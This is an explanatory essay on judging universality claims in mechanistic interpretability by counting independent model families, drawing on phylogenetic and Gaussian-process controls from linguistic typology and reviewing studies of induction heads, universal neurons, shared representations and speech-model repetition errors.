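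### A Gaussian process for contact

A tree accounts for inheritance but not for borrowing. To include borrowing, typologists add a second covariance matrix in which the entry for two languages depends on how far apart they are on the map. A common choice is

k(d) = g² × e^(−d²/(2L²))

where d is the distance, g² is the amount of variation due to contact and L determines how fast its influence fades. The regression estimates g and L from the data. With L = 0.3, the correlation due to contact is 0.80 at a distance of 0.2, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.9. Statisticians call this kind of model a Gaussian process. The full covariance is the sum of the parts for inheritance, contact and individual noise.

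A team has to decide how to measure the distance between models, since models have no physical location. Overlap in training data is the most direct measure, but a distance must be the same in both directions, and overlap often isn't. For the Tamil text in C4 and CulturaX, it was 58 per cent one way and 7 per cent the other. Dividing the shared text by all the distinct text in the two datasets gives an overlap of about 0.07, while the geometric mean of the two percentages gives 0.20. The distance, 1 minus the overlap, is then 0.93 or 0.80, and neither is obviously right. Since most developers keep their data private, the team will usually have to guess the distances and run the analysis with several sets of guesses.

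The distance between two models could also be the number of distillation steps between them or the time between their release dates, because models trained in the same months probably learned from similar web pages. Distances based on the models' answers would bring back the circularity of behavioural trees. The same distance may also mean different things in different places. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker note that 100 kilometres in Siberia are not the same as 100 kilometres in the Amazon. Similarly, a 10 per cent overlap between two datasets might matter more if the shared tenth contains all their code. Some tables of distances don't produce a valid covariance matrix, so the team should check for this before fitting anything.

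Guzmán Naranjo and Becker also measured how much each correction helps. They used 778 languages to test whether verb-object order predicts a preference for prefixes or suffixes, and scored each regression on how well it predicted held-out languages.

| Controls used | Score relative to the best |
|---|---|
| Tree and Gaussian process | 0 |
| Tree only | −15.9 |
| Family intercepts and Gaussian process | −16.1 |
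| Family intercepts and continent-sized areas | −55.7 |
| None | −221.1 |

Simple intercepts for families and areas achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement, so they are useful to a team without a good tree. But they made the effect of word order look more certain than it was. With the tree and the Gaussian process, the effect was mild and could have been due to chance.

### What happened to 191 language universals

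*Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, by Annemarie Verkerk and colleagues (2025), shows how much difference such controls make across a whole field. From an archive of more than 2,000 proposed universals, the team kept those they could test with Grambank's data. They split complex claims into simple ones of the form "if X, then Y", which gave them 191 universals. Each test used between 329 and 2,226 languages.

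The first regressions had no controls, and 174 of the 191 universals (91 per cent) passed, meaning that the 95 per cent interval for the link between X and Y excluded zero. The second set controlled for ancestry and geography, with each test run on 100 possible trees of the world's languages, and only 89 (47 per cent) passed.

A third test checked whether the two features in each of those 89 universals had changed together over time. It compared two accounts of how languages changed along the tree. In the first, the features change independently. In the second, the rate at which one feature changes depends on the state of the other, so a language that puts nouns before numerals might be quicker to start putting nouns before adjectives. The second account was clearly better for 60 universals, or 31 per cent of the original list.

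| Type of universal | Example | Passed both controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A language with a special form for two things also has a plural | 24 of 30 |
| Narrow word order | Verb-final languages have postpositions | 24 of 65 |
| Broad word order | Links between word order and other grammar, such as case endings | 8 of 72 |
| Other | Mostly links between two kinds of word form | 4 of 24 |

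Verkerk and colleagues conclude that many proposed universals are artefacts of sampling related and neighbouring languages. That is probably right about the list as a whole, but not necessarily about each universal that failed. Controlling for ancestry and location widens the uncertainty interval as well as moving the estimate, so some real but weak links will have failed too.

The team also checked whether the failures came from poor samples. Many of the best-supported universals date from the 1960s and 1970s, when linguists often worked from small samples made up mainly of Eurasian languages. Neither the size of the original sample nor its geographical bias affected whether a universal passed. The type of claim mattered much more, as the table shows, and sweeping claims about a whole language generally did badly. So a claim based on three related models may well be true, and it would be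 a mistake to dismiss it because of its sample alone.

Good samples are still necessary, since 102 of the 191 universals failed the first controlled test and nothing about the original samples indicated which ones would fail. The comparison may understate the value of a large sample, because even the larger original samples were small compared with Grambank.

The wording of a claim can also change the result. Greenberg claimed that exclusively suffixing languages have postpositions and exclusively prefixing languages have prepositions, and Verkerk and colleagues list this claim among the failures. Jäger tested a graded version on 422 languages, scoring each on a five-step scale from strongly suffixing to strongly prefixing, and found a positive correlation both between families (0.73) and within them (0.35). The two analyses used different databases and trees, but the change from an absolute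 claim to a graded one probably explains part of the difference in results.

### Rerunning four published studies

Typologists have also reanalysed the data from four published studies using a tree and a Gaussian process. The results were mixed, and it was not obvious from the original studies which findings would hold.

Dryer's 2018 study of how languages order nouns, adjectives, numerals and demonstratives used careful sampling to correct the frequency of each order, and the new estimates mostly matched Dryer's. The clearest exception was the order "these three books good". Dryer's correction made it more common than in the raw data, while the new analysis put its expected frequency close to zero, because the order is concentrated in a few regions, such as Western Europe and the Amazon, and contact between languages could account for nearly all of its occurrences.

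Ilja Seržant's 2021 explanation of why Slavic languages have kept so many of their old verb endings did less well. Seržant pointed to an east–west gradient across Eurasia and to contact with conservative neighbours, such as the Uralic languages. The gradient disappeared once the analysis allowed for more complex geographical patterns. Losses were concentrated around Western Europe and southern India, and the Slavic languages may have kept their endings simply because they were far from both. Even that is uncertain, since a regression with only the language family tree predicted the data as well as one that also included geography.

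Thomas Berg's 2020 study used hand-balanced sampling and seems to have overestimated how common gender marking is. The fourth study, by Olena Shcherbakova and colleagues (2023), is the most worrying because it had already used a tree to correct for ancestry. It found no overall link between how much grammar languages mark on nouns and how much they mark on verbs. The new analysis of the same data found a weak positive correlation of around 0.3. It also clearly confirmed only two of the ten links between specific features that the original study had supported. A correction for ancestry therefore doesn't settle a question by itself, because two reasonable corrections can disagree.

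### Should researchers select or model?

Macklin-Cordes and Round make the strongest claim for modelling. They write that sampling "can never achieve independence" and discards most of the data, whereas tree-based methods achieve independence and keep all the data.

Levinson, Greenhill and colleagues (2011), in *Universal typological dependencies should be detectable in the history of language families*, explain the first half of this claim. A sample with one language from each genus still includes languages from the same family, which are related by definition. They argue that spreading the sample across continents hardly helps, because people settled the Americas not long before the ancestor of the Indo-European languages was spoken, and all languages may descend from one or a few ancestors.

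They also point out that the evidence for a causal link between two traits is stronger when the traits arose together in three separate lineages than when every case inherited them from one ancestor. A researcher needs the tree to tell these situations apart.

Guzmán Naranjo and Becker tested whether including extra related languages distorts the estimates. They added ten more copies of each of ten Indo-European languages to their data, and the estimates barely changed, even with simple family intercepts. If related languages distort the estimates so little, there is not much reason to discard them.

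One objection is that these methods achieve independence only if the tree is right, and trees are uncertain. Jäger's tree, built automatically from word lists, correctly groups 59 of the 84 families that have at least four languages in the tree, but it splits Afro-Asiatic into seven groups and makes Greek the closest relative of Germanic. Shcherbakova and colleagues found strong evidence for a trade-off between noun and verb marking in Indo-European when they used one published tree, and none when they used another.

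Levinson and colleagues answer that researchers should average over a large set of plausible trees, as Verkerk and colleagues later did. Averaging accounts for uncertainty that the tree-building method can detect, but every tree in the set may share the same mistake. Verkerk and colleagues therefore repeated their first controlled test using family membership instead of the tree, and 67 of the 89 universals still passed.

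Researchers often know how networks branched from one another better than linguists know how languages did, because tests on the weights can confirm it. Branch lengths are harder to determine. Nobody has established whether fine-tuning on ten problems should count as a long branch or a short one, and the 0.8 and 0.3 in the four-model example were guesses. A team should at least try other values and report whether the conclusion changes.

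The other reply is that a few families, or a few changes, provide little data for an estimate. Levinson and colleagues counted about 107 changes of word order in the history of the Austronesian languages but only 12 in Bantu, and they accept that they could conclude little about Bantu with their method. They had originally found that links between word orders were specific to particular families, and critics objected that four families were too few to detect a general tendency. The critics seem to have been at least partly right, because the 2025 study, which had far more languages, found support for 24 narrow word-order universals. Two of the four original authors, Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray, also worked on that study.

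False positives can also occur when traits have changed only a few times. Hair and mammary glands each evolved once in mammals, which isn't enough to show whether one led to the other. *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* reports that a widely used test, Pagel's Discrete, nevertheless indicates that they evolved together. Verkerk and colleagues used the same kind of test for their final 60 universals. The risk of false positives is smaller for those universals, because they had already passed a different test and the two whose histories the team mapped recur in many language families. The risk would be serious for neural networks, because if one base model introduced both a new attention design and a new circuit, a hundred descendants could make the two look firmly linked.

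Modelling ancestry is the better approach for data that already exist. But the sampling frame of 25 models has only eight families, which is probably too few to support more structure than family intercepts, so a tree with a Gaussian process is best used only as a check.

### Six speech models from three families

*Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) shows how little three model families can establish, even when the effect is large and appears in every model. The study tested programs that read text aloud. When a sentence repeats a word many times, as in "The dog was very very very … big", these programs tend to say it the wrong number of times. The study paired each such sentence with one of the same length that used different words. With six or more repetitions, the models said the right number of words in 94.3 per cent of the varied sentences but only 18.2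 per cent of the repetitive ones.

The main results come from six models in only three families: three sizes of Llasa, two sizes of Qwen3-TTS, and XTTS-v2. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was at least 60 percentage points in every model. The team could estimate this gap more or less precisely, depending on what the estimate was meant to cover.

| What the estimate describes | Gap (points) | 95 per cent interval |
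|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models, treated as separate cases | 76.7 | 68.4 to 84.4 |
| A typical family, allowing for differences between families | 74.9 | 41.5 to 89.4 |
| A new family | 65.3 | 5.9 to 93.3 |
| A new family, assuming that families could differ much more | 52.3 | −1.6 to 96.1 |

The intervals widen because three families provide very little information about how much families vary. The regression therefore also depends on an assumption about that variation made in advance, and the last two rows differ only in that assumption. Under the looser assumption, the data can't rule out a new family with no gap.

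Some methods understate the uncertainty that comes from having few families. When Borodin and colleagues resampled the three family averages at random, the interval ran from 71.1 to 78.9, which is narrower than the one for six separate models. Those limits are the lowest and highest of the three averages, because the mean of a resample can't fall outside the range of the original values. A standard interval that accounts for having only three values ran from 65.6 to 85.2, and even that is an interval for the average across families, not for the result in a new family.

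The team then tested its prediction on CosyVoice 2, a model from a fourth family held out of the analysis. The gap was 64.4 points, within a point of the prediction. This is good evidence that the failure extends beyond the first three families, but the close match is partly luck, because the interval around the prediction ran from 6 to 93 points. VITS, which generates speech by a different method and sets a duration for each token, showed no such gap, so a claim about all speech models would have been false.

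These results concern behaviour, and Borodin and colleagues reject one proposed mechanism without identifying the cause. The same arithmetic would apply to a circuit. A team that finds a circuit in six models from three families should report the interval for a new family as well as the average, because a universality claim covers families that nobody has examined.

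## Judging published universality claims by their samples

The speech study measured behaviour. Most published claims of universality are about what happens inside models, but the same counting applies to them. Each sample should be compared with what the authors claimed in the paper, since several claimed less than their titles suggest. Any limit on the exception rate is a best case, because the formula assumes random sampling, and these teams studied models they had trained themselves or could easily download.

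### Many models from one developer

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as a model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Their evidence came from following 34 transformers through training and from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

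They also graded that evidence themselves, rating it strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks. For large models, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational, and they called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

The 34 models count as one family because one developer, Anthropic, trained them. Finding no exception in one family rules out only exception rates above 95 per cent. The sample is much better evidence about model size, since induction heads formed at every size among the models with more than one layer. The experiment with altered keys is also stronger evidence than the number of families suggests, because changing a suspected cause changed the effect. The widest claim the study supports is that this developer's multi-layer transformers form induction heads when their in-context learning improves,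 and that in the small models the heads cause much of the improvement.

Xu has since added models from other developers. Xu looked for heads that give the right earlier token at least 50 times the attention it would get if they spread their attention evenly, then ablated those heads together. In each of the 2,000 test sequences, a random pair of tokens appears once, and the first token of the pair later appears again.

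| Model | Heads ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After ablating random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Xu's evidence is weaker than the claim that the circuit is "causally necessary in every model tested". OLMo 1B got only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before the ablation, and one afterwards. In OLMoE, ablating random heads removed almost three-quarters of the accuracy. A single random draw is also a poor control. When Xu made nine random draws of a larger set of heads in Pythia-1B, accuracy after ablation ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent. The result for OLMoE looks better on ordinary web text, where ablating its four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random ones.

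Xu ran similar tests on a GPT-2-style model and two smaller Pythia models. The six models come from three developers, since OLMo and OLMoE share one. With Anthropic's models, that makes four families, all with induction heads, so the upper limit on the exception rate is 53 per cent. One more unrelated family with induction heads would bring the limit below 50 per cent and justify the word "most". These experiments test whether a model copies a repeated sequence, so they add little evidence for the hypothesis about in-context learning in general.

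*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also studies a single family, which is an advantage for its question. It follows circuits through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between sizes can't come from the data. The paper reports that abilities, and the components behind them, appear after similar numbers of tokens at every size, and that the algorithm persists even when different heads come to implement it.

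This supports a claim about the Pythia family at those sizes. Trott later added seeds, though only for previous-token heads. Some of the apparent turnover of heads between checkpoints could also be extraction noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got quite different circuits from repeated runs on a single Pythia model.

### What five seeds can show

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how often the same neuron turns up in separately trained networks. They used five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, all from a replication of OpenAI's models, with a supporting test on the Pythia family. For each neuron in one seed, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity matched it best over 100 million tokens. Some neuron will always match fairly well by luck, so they subtracted the best match available after randomly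 rotating the other model's layers:

excess correlation = average over the other seeds of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation after rotation)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 after rotation has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) in one GPT-2 medium model met this threshold. The share was the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

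They distinguish four things that two networks might share: their outputs, the steps of the computation, the information in their representations, and individual components that do the same job. Their result concerns only the last of these. They varied the seed because that is probably the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity between seeds is a rough ceiling on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

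For this reason, the negative result generalises further than the positive one. If fewer than 5 per cent of neurons recur when the architecture and the data are the same, most neurons are unlikely to recur across developers. This doesn't rule out shared features, since *Polymorphism Is Rotation* later found that features in Pythia-70m often align across seeds after a rotation of the whole activation space.

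Some neurons do recur. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Gurnee and colleagues picked these neurons because they recurred, so the formula that would normally put the limit on the exception rate at 45 per cent, given five seeds without an exception, doesn't apply. Suppose that a neuron develops in only half of all training runs. If the first seed has it, the other four will all have it one time in 16, and a search through nearly 100,000 neurons could turn up many such cases. Looking for the same neurons in a few new seeds would give a fair estimate of the exception rate.

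### Recounting 23 models by family

The largest sample of families comes from Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They studied how a word's representation shifts when its context changes, for example when a prompt asks about the sensory properties of a candle instead of just mentioning one. They claim that words which shift in similar directions in one model also do so in another. This claim is about representations, so the study did not need to find a circuit to support it.

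The 23 models include six from Qwen2.5, six from Pythia, four from Llama, four from Mistral, two from Gemma 2 and one from DeepSeek. According to the paper's appendix, three of the Mistral models were made by pruning and distilling a larger one, and the fourth is a version of that larger model. Readers need this information to recount the sample.

Similarity within model families can't explain the generally high similarity between models, because 210 of the 253 possible pairs combine models from different families. However, each model belongs to 22 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the very small p-values that Hu and colleagues report for this comparison overstate the evidence.

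Relatives are a bigger problem for another of their results. They compared each model's shifts with those of Qwen2.5-32B and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were more similar to it. The correlation was 0.779. Leaving out the reference model and the Pythia models, which had no scores, this result rests on 16 models. A standard test of a correlation r between n independent cases uses

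t = r × √( (n − 2)/(1 − r²) )

and the p-value follows from t and n. Here is the same correlation with three ways of counting the cases:

| Unit counted | Cases | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 0.0004 |
| Weight lineage, with the four Mistral models as one | 13 | 0.002 |
| Family | 5 | 0.12 |

The correlation with capability remains statistically significant when models are counted by lineage, but not when they are counted by family. This recount assumes that the correlation would stay at 0.779 in each row, and checking that would require the individual similarity scores. The correlation could well fall, because three of the four highest MMLU scores among the 16 belong to Mistral models, which may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to capability. Hu and colleagues say that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

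The central claim, that models share the pattern of shifts, holds up much better, because its best test already uses one model per family:

1. Take about 1,000 words and set a fifth of them aside.
2. For each word set aside, measure in Qwen2.5-7B how closely its shift resembles the shifts of the remaining words.
3. In a second model, average the remaining words' shifts, using those resemblances as weights.
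4. Compare this prediction with the word's actual shift in the second model.

The predictions were better than chance in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but no better than noise when the weights were shuffled. Each of these models comes from a different family, so counting by family still gives three successes out of three. However, every prediction starts from the same Qwen model, and three successes out of three still allow an exception rate as high as 63 per cent. The sample therefore supports the claim that several unrelated families share this structure, at least for English words, but not yet the claim that most families do.

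### Findings that stay inside one family

*Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) tests 12 models from five families, but five of the 12 are Microsoft's Phi models, so the sample is less broad than it looks. Noël treated each layer's attention as a network of tokens and measured its connectivity, which is close to zero when the tokens fall into nearly separate groups. In layer 2 of Phi-3-mini, connectivity was about 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones such as "The book was written by the man." In nine other languages, there was little or no difference between active and passive sentences.

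Averaged over layers 2 to 5, English connectivity fell by 0.62 in Phi-3-mini and 0.64 in Phi-3.5-mini. It changed by at most 0.04 in six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and hardly at all in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-4. The collapse therefore appears in two of the 11 models for which Noël reports this measurement. Noël calls Phi-3.5 a replication, but the two models are successive releases from one developer, so it's closer to a second measurement of the same case.

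Testing the whole Phi line was a good decision. If the study had stopped at Phi-3, synthetic training data might have seemed responsible for the collapse. Noël dropped that explanation because earlier and later Phi models don't have the problem, and now attributes the collapse to a shift from training mainly on code to training for chat. Testing this conditional claim would require several unrelated families that went through such a shift and several that didn't, but the sample has only one that did. Noël acknowledges that settling the question requires training identical architectures on different curricula.

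The paper also gives conflicting figures for Phi-2's connectivity for English, which its explanation depends on. One table puts it at 0.20 to 0.30, which would leave it little room to fall, and another puts it at 0.94. The size of the collapse is also uncertain, since a separate check on Phi-3 with different sentences found an average fall of only 0.18. The evidence supports a claim about Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Noël's ablations of heads in layer 2 make that claim fairly detailed for Phi-3-mini.

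One of Xu's findings also weakened as the sample grew. Xu ranked each model's heads by how varied their output was during training, examined the top 20.8 per cent, and counted those with a recognisable attention pattern. They made up 19.4 per cent of all heads in the GPT-2-style model, 18.8 per cent in Pythia-160M and 16.9 per cent in Pythia-410M. These figures were bound to be similar, and so to look nearly constant, because Xu examined the same share of heads in each model and recognised most of them.

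A different procedure counted heads with more induction-like attention than chance would produce. The share was 18.1 and 18.5 per cent in the two smaller Pythia models, 25.8 per cent in Pythia-1B, 4.7 per cent in OLMo 1B and 27.3 per cent in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to one family and a range of sizes.

### What two models can refute

A comparison of two models can refute a general claim but can't support one. *What, Where, and How* compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, it finds the neurons active in every prompt that uses the concept, then excludes those also active when the keyword merely appears in a comment, a string or a variable name, which leaves the neurons specific to the concept.

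Concepts with the most specific circuitry in one model tend to have the most specific circuitry in the other, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The p-values are below one in ten million, but they reflect the number of concepts. They show that the similarity between these two models isn't due to chance, but not whether a third model would share it. This is the reverse of Clark's problem with nouns and verbs, because there are many items (the concepts) and only two participants (the models).

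Concept-specific circuitry peaks around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (roughly 65 per cent of the way through) and layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (roughly 20 per cent). Within each model, the peak is at nearly the same depth for both languages, so the difference seems to come from the models rather than the languages. If the measurements are comparable, this refutes any claim that all code models handle a given concept at the same relative depth. They may not be fully comparable, because a neuron in either model counts as active if its output exceeds 0.5, and a difference in the overall scale of the outputs could shift the peak.

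The causal evidence is even narrower, since ablation clearly supported the circuits for four of the seven concepts whose results the paper lists, all in Qwen and in Python. *What, Where, and How* restricts its claims to these two models and two languages. It also makes predictions that results from a third model could contradict, such as that a model whose circuitry peaks early should share more neurons between the two languages.

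### Six families without a comparison

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce the software library CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested it on one model from each of six developers (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2), the best-balanced sample among these studies. Each model did two tasks, the name-completion task and one that requires giving a number greater than another.

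In all 12 combinations, patching in the circuit recovered at least 91 per cent of the behaviour. Circuits from three different samples of prompts had average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92. These overlaps are less impressive because the setting kept 70 per cent of components in the cases for which the paper gives counts, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the share of the behaviour that remained ranged from 24 to 100 per cent.

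Seth and colleagues don't compare components across models, so their study can't show whether the six models use the same mechanism, and they don't claim it does. They tested whether the software works across model families, and six unrelated successes put the upper limit on the exception rate at 39 per cent. That is enough to conclude that the method finds stable circuits for these tasks in most open models of similar size. Researchers could use the results to test universality by sorting each circuit's heads by role, using the same coding sheet for all six models.

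### The verdicts

| Study | Models | Tasks or text | Test of sameness | Widest claim the sample supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 34, from one developer | Repeated random tokens; ordinary text | Attention and copying | This developer's multi-layer transformers form induction heads |
| Xu, on induction | 6, from three developers | Repeated random tokens; some web text | Attention, then ablation | Several families need a few such heads to copy repeated tokens |
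| *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | One family, several sizes, many checkpoints | Short circuit tasks | Algorithm and roles of components | Pythia models of these sizes keep their algorithms during training |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Five seeds at each of two GPT-2 sizes; Pythia-160M | 100 million tokens of text | Neurons active on the same tokens | Few individual neurons recur, even across seeds |
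| Hu and colleagues | 23, from six families; four families in the prediction test | English words in set contexts | Relations between shifts | Several families share the structure; the link with capability is unproven |
| Noël | 12, from five families, five of them Phi | Active and passive sentences in ten languages | Change in connectivity | Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini show the collapse |
| *What, Where, and How* | 2, from two developers | 115 programming concepts | Ranking and depth of specific circuitry | These two models agree on which concepts get circuitry and differ on depth |
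| Seth and colleagues | 6, from six families | Two short tasks | None between models | The method finds stable circuits in most open models of similar size |

### Function, timing, position and components

Among claims about circuits, those about function have the broadest support. Models from four developers contain attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, and removing those heads damages the behaviour in every model where researchers have tried it. Hu and colleagues' finding is about as broad, but it concerns how models represent words, and models with the same representations could still process those representations differently.

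Models from three developers support the claim about timing, but the figures are hard to combine. Olsson and colleagues report timing in tokens, while Xu reports it as a share of each model's training, at most 2.1 per cent. That share is about 6.3 billion tokens for Pythia, but it would be about 63 billion for a model trained on ten times as many tokens. "Early in training" therefore holds across model families, but the closer agreement in token counts across model sizes has been shown mainly within Pythia.

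Evidence is mixed on whether similar components appear at similar depths in different models. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in another seed tended to be in the same layer, and Hu and colleagues found that layers at similar relative depths resemble each other across families. But the two code models differ greatly in depth, and so do the induction heads that Xu found. In three models with 16 layers each, these heads are in layers 4 and 7 of Pythia-1B, layers 2, 4 and 12 of OLMo 1B, and layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 of OLMoE. A layer's depth may be a reasonable guide to the kind of information it holds, but it poorly predicts whether a particular circuit will be there.

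Claims about exact components have the least support. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* asks why a model has more than one induction head, and the number varies between models. Ablating two heads removed 95 per cent of the behaviour in OLMo 1B. In Pythia-410M, ablating three removed 77 per cent and ablating eight removed 97 per cent.

Even within one model, the list of components depends on the method used to find them. For name completion in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each method with a reference set of 15 attention heads from earlier research. The EAP-IG list included nine of those heads and the CD-T list included none, although the CD-T circuit recovered 89 per cent of the behaviour under patching.

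Exact components do recur when models share weights, as in the GPT-2-style model that kept its five induction heads when its training text changed.
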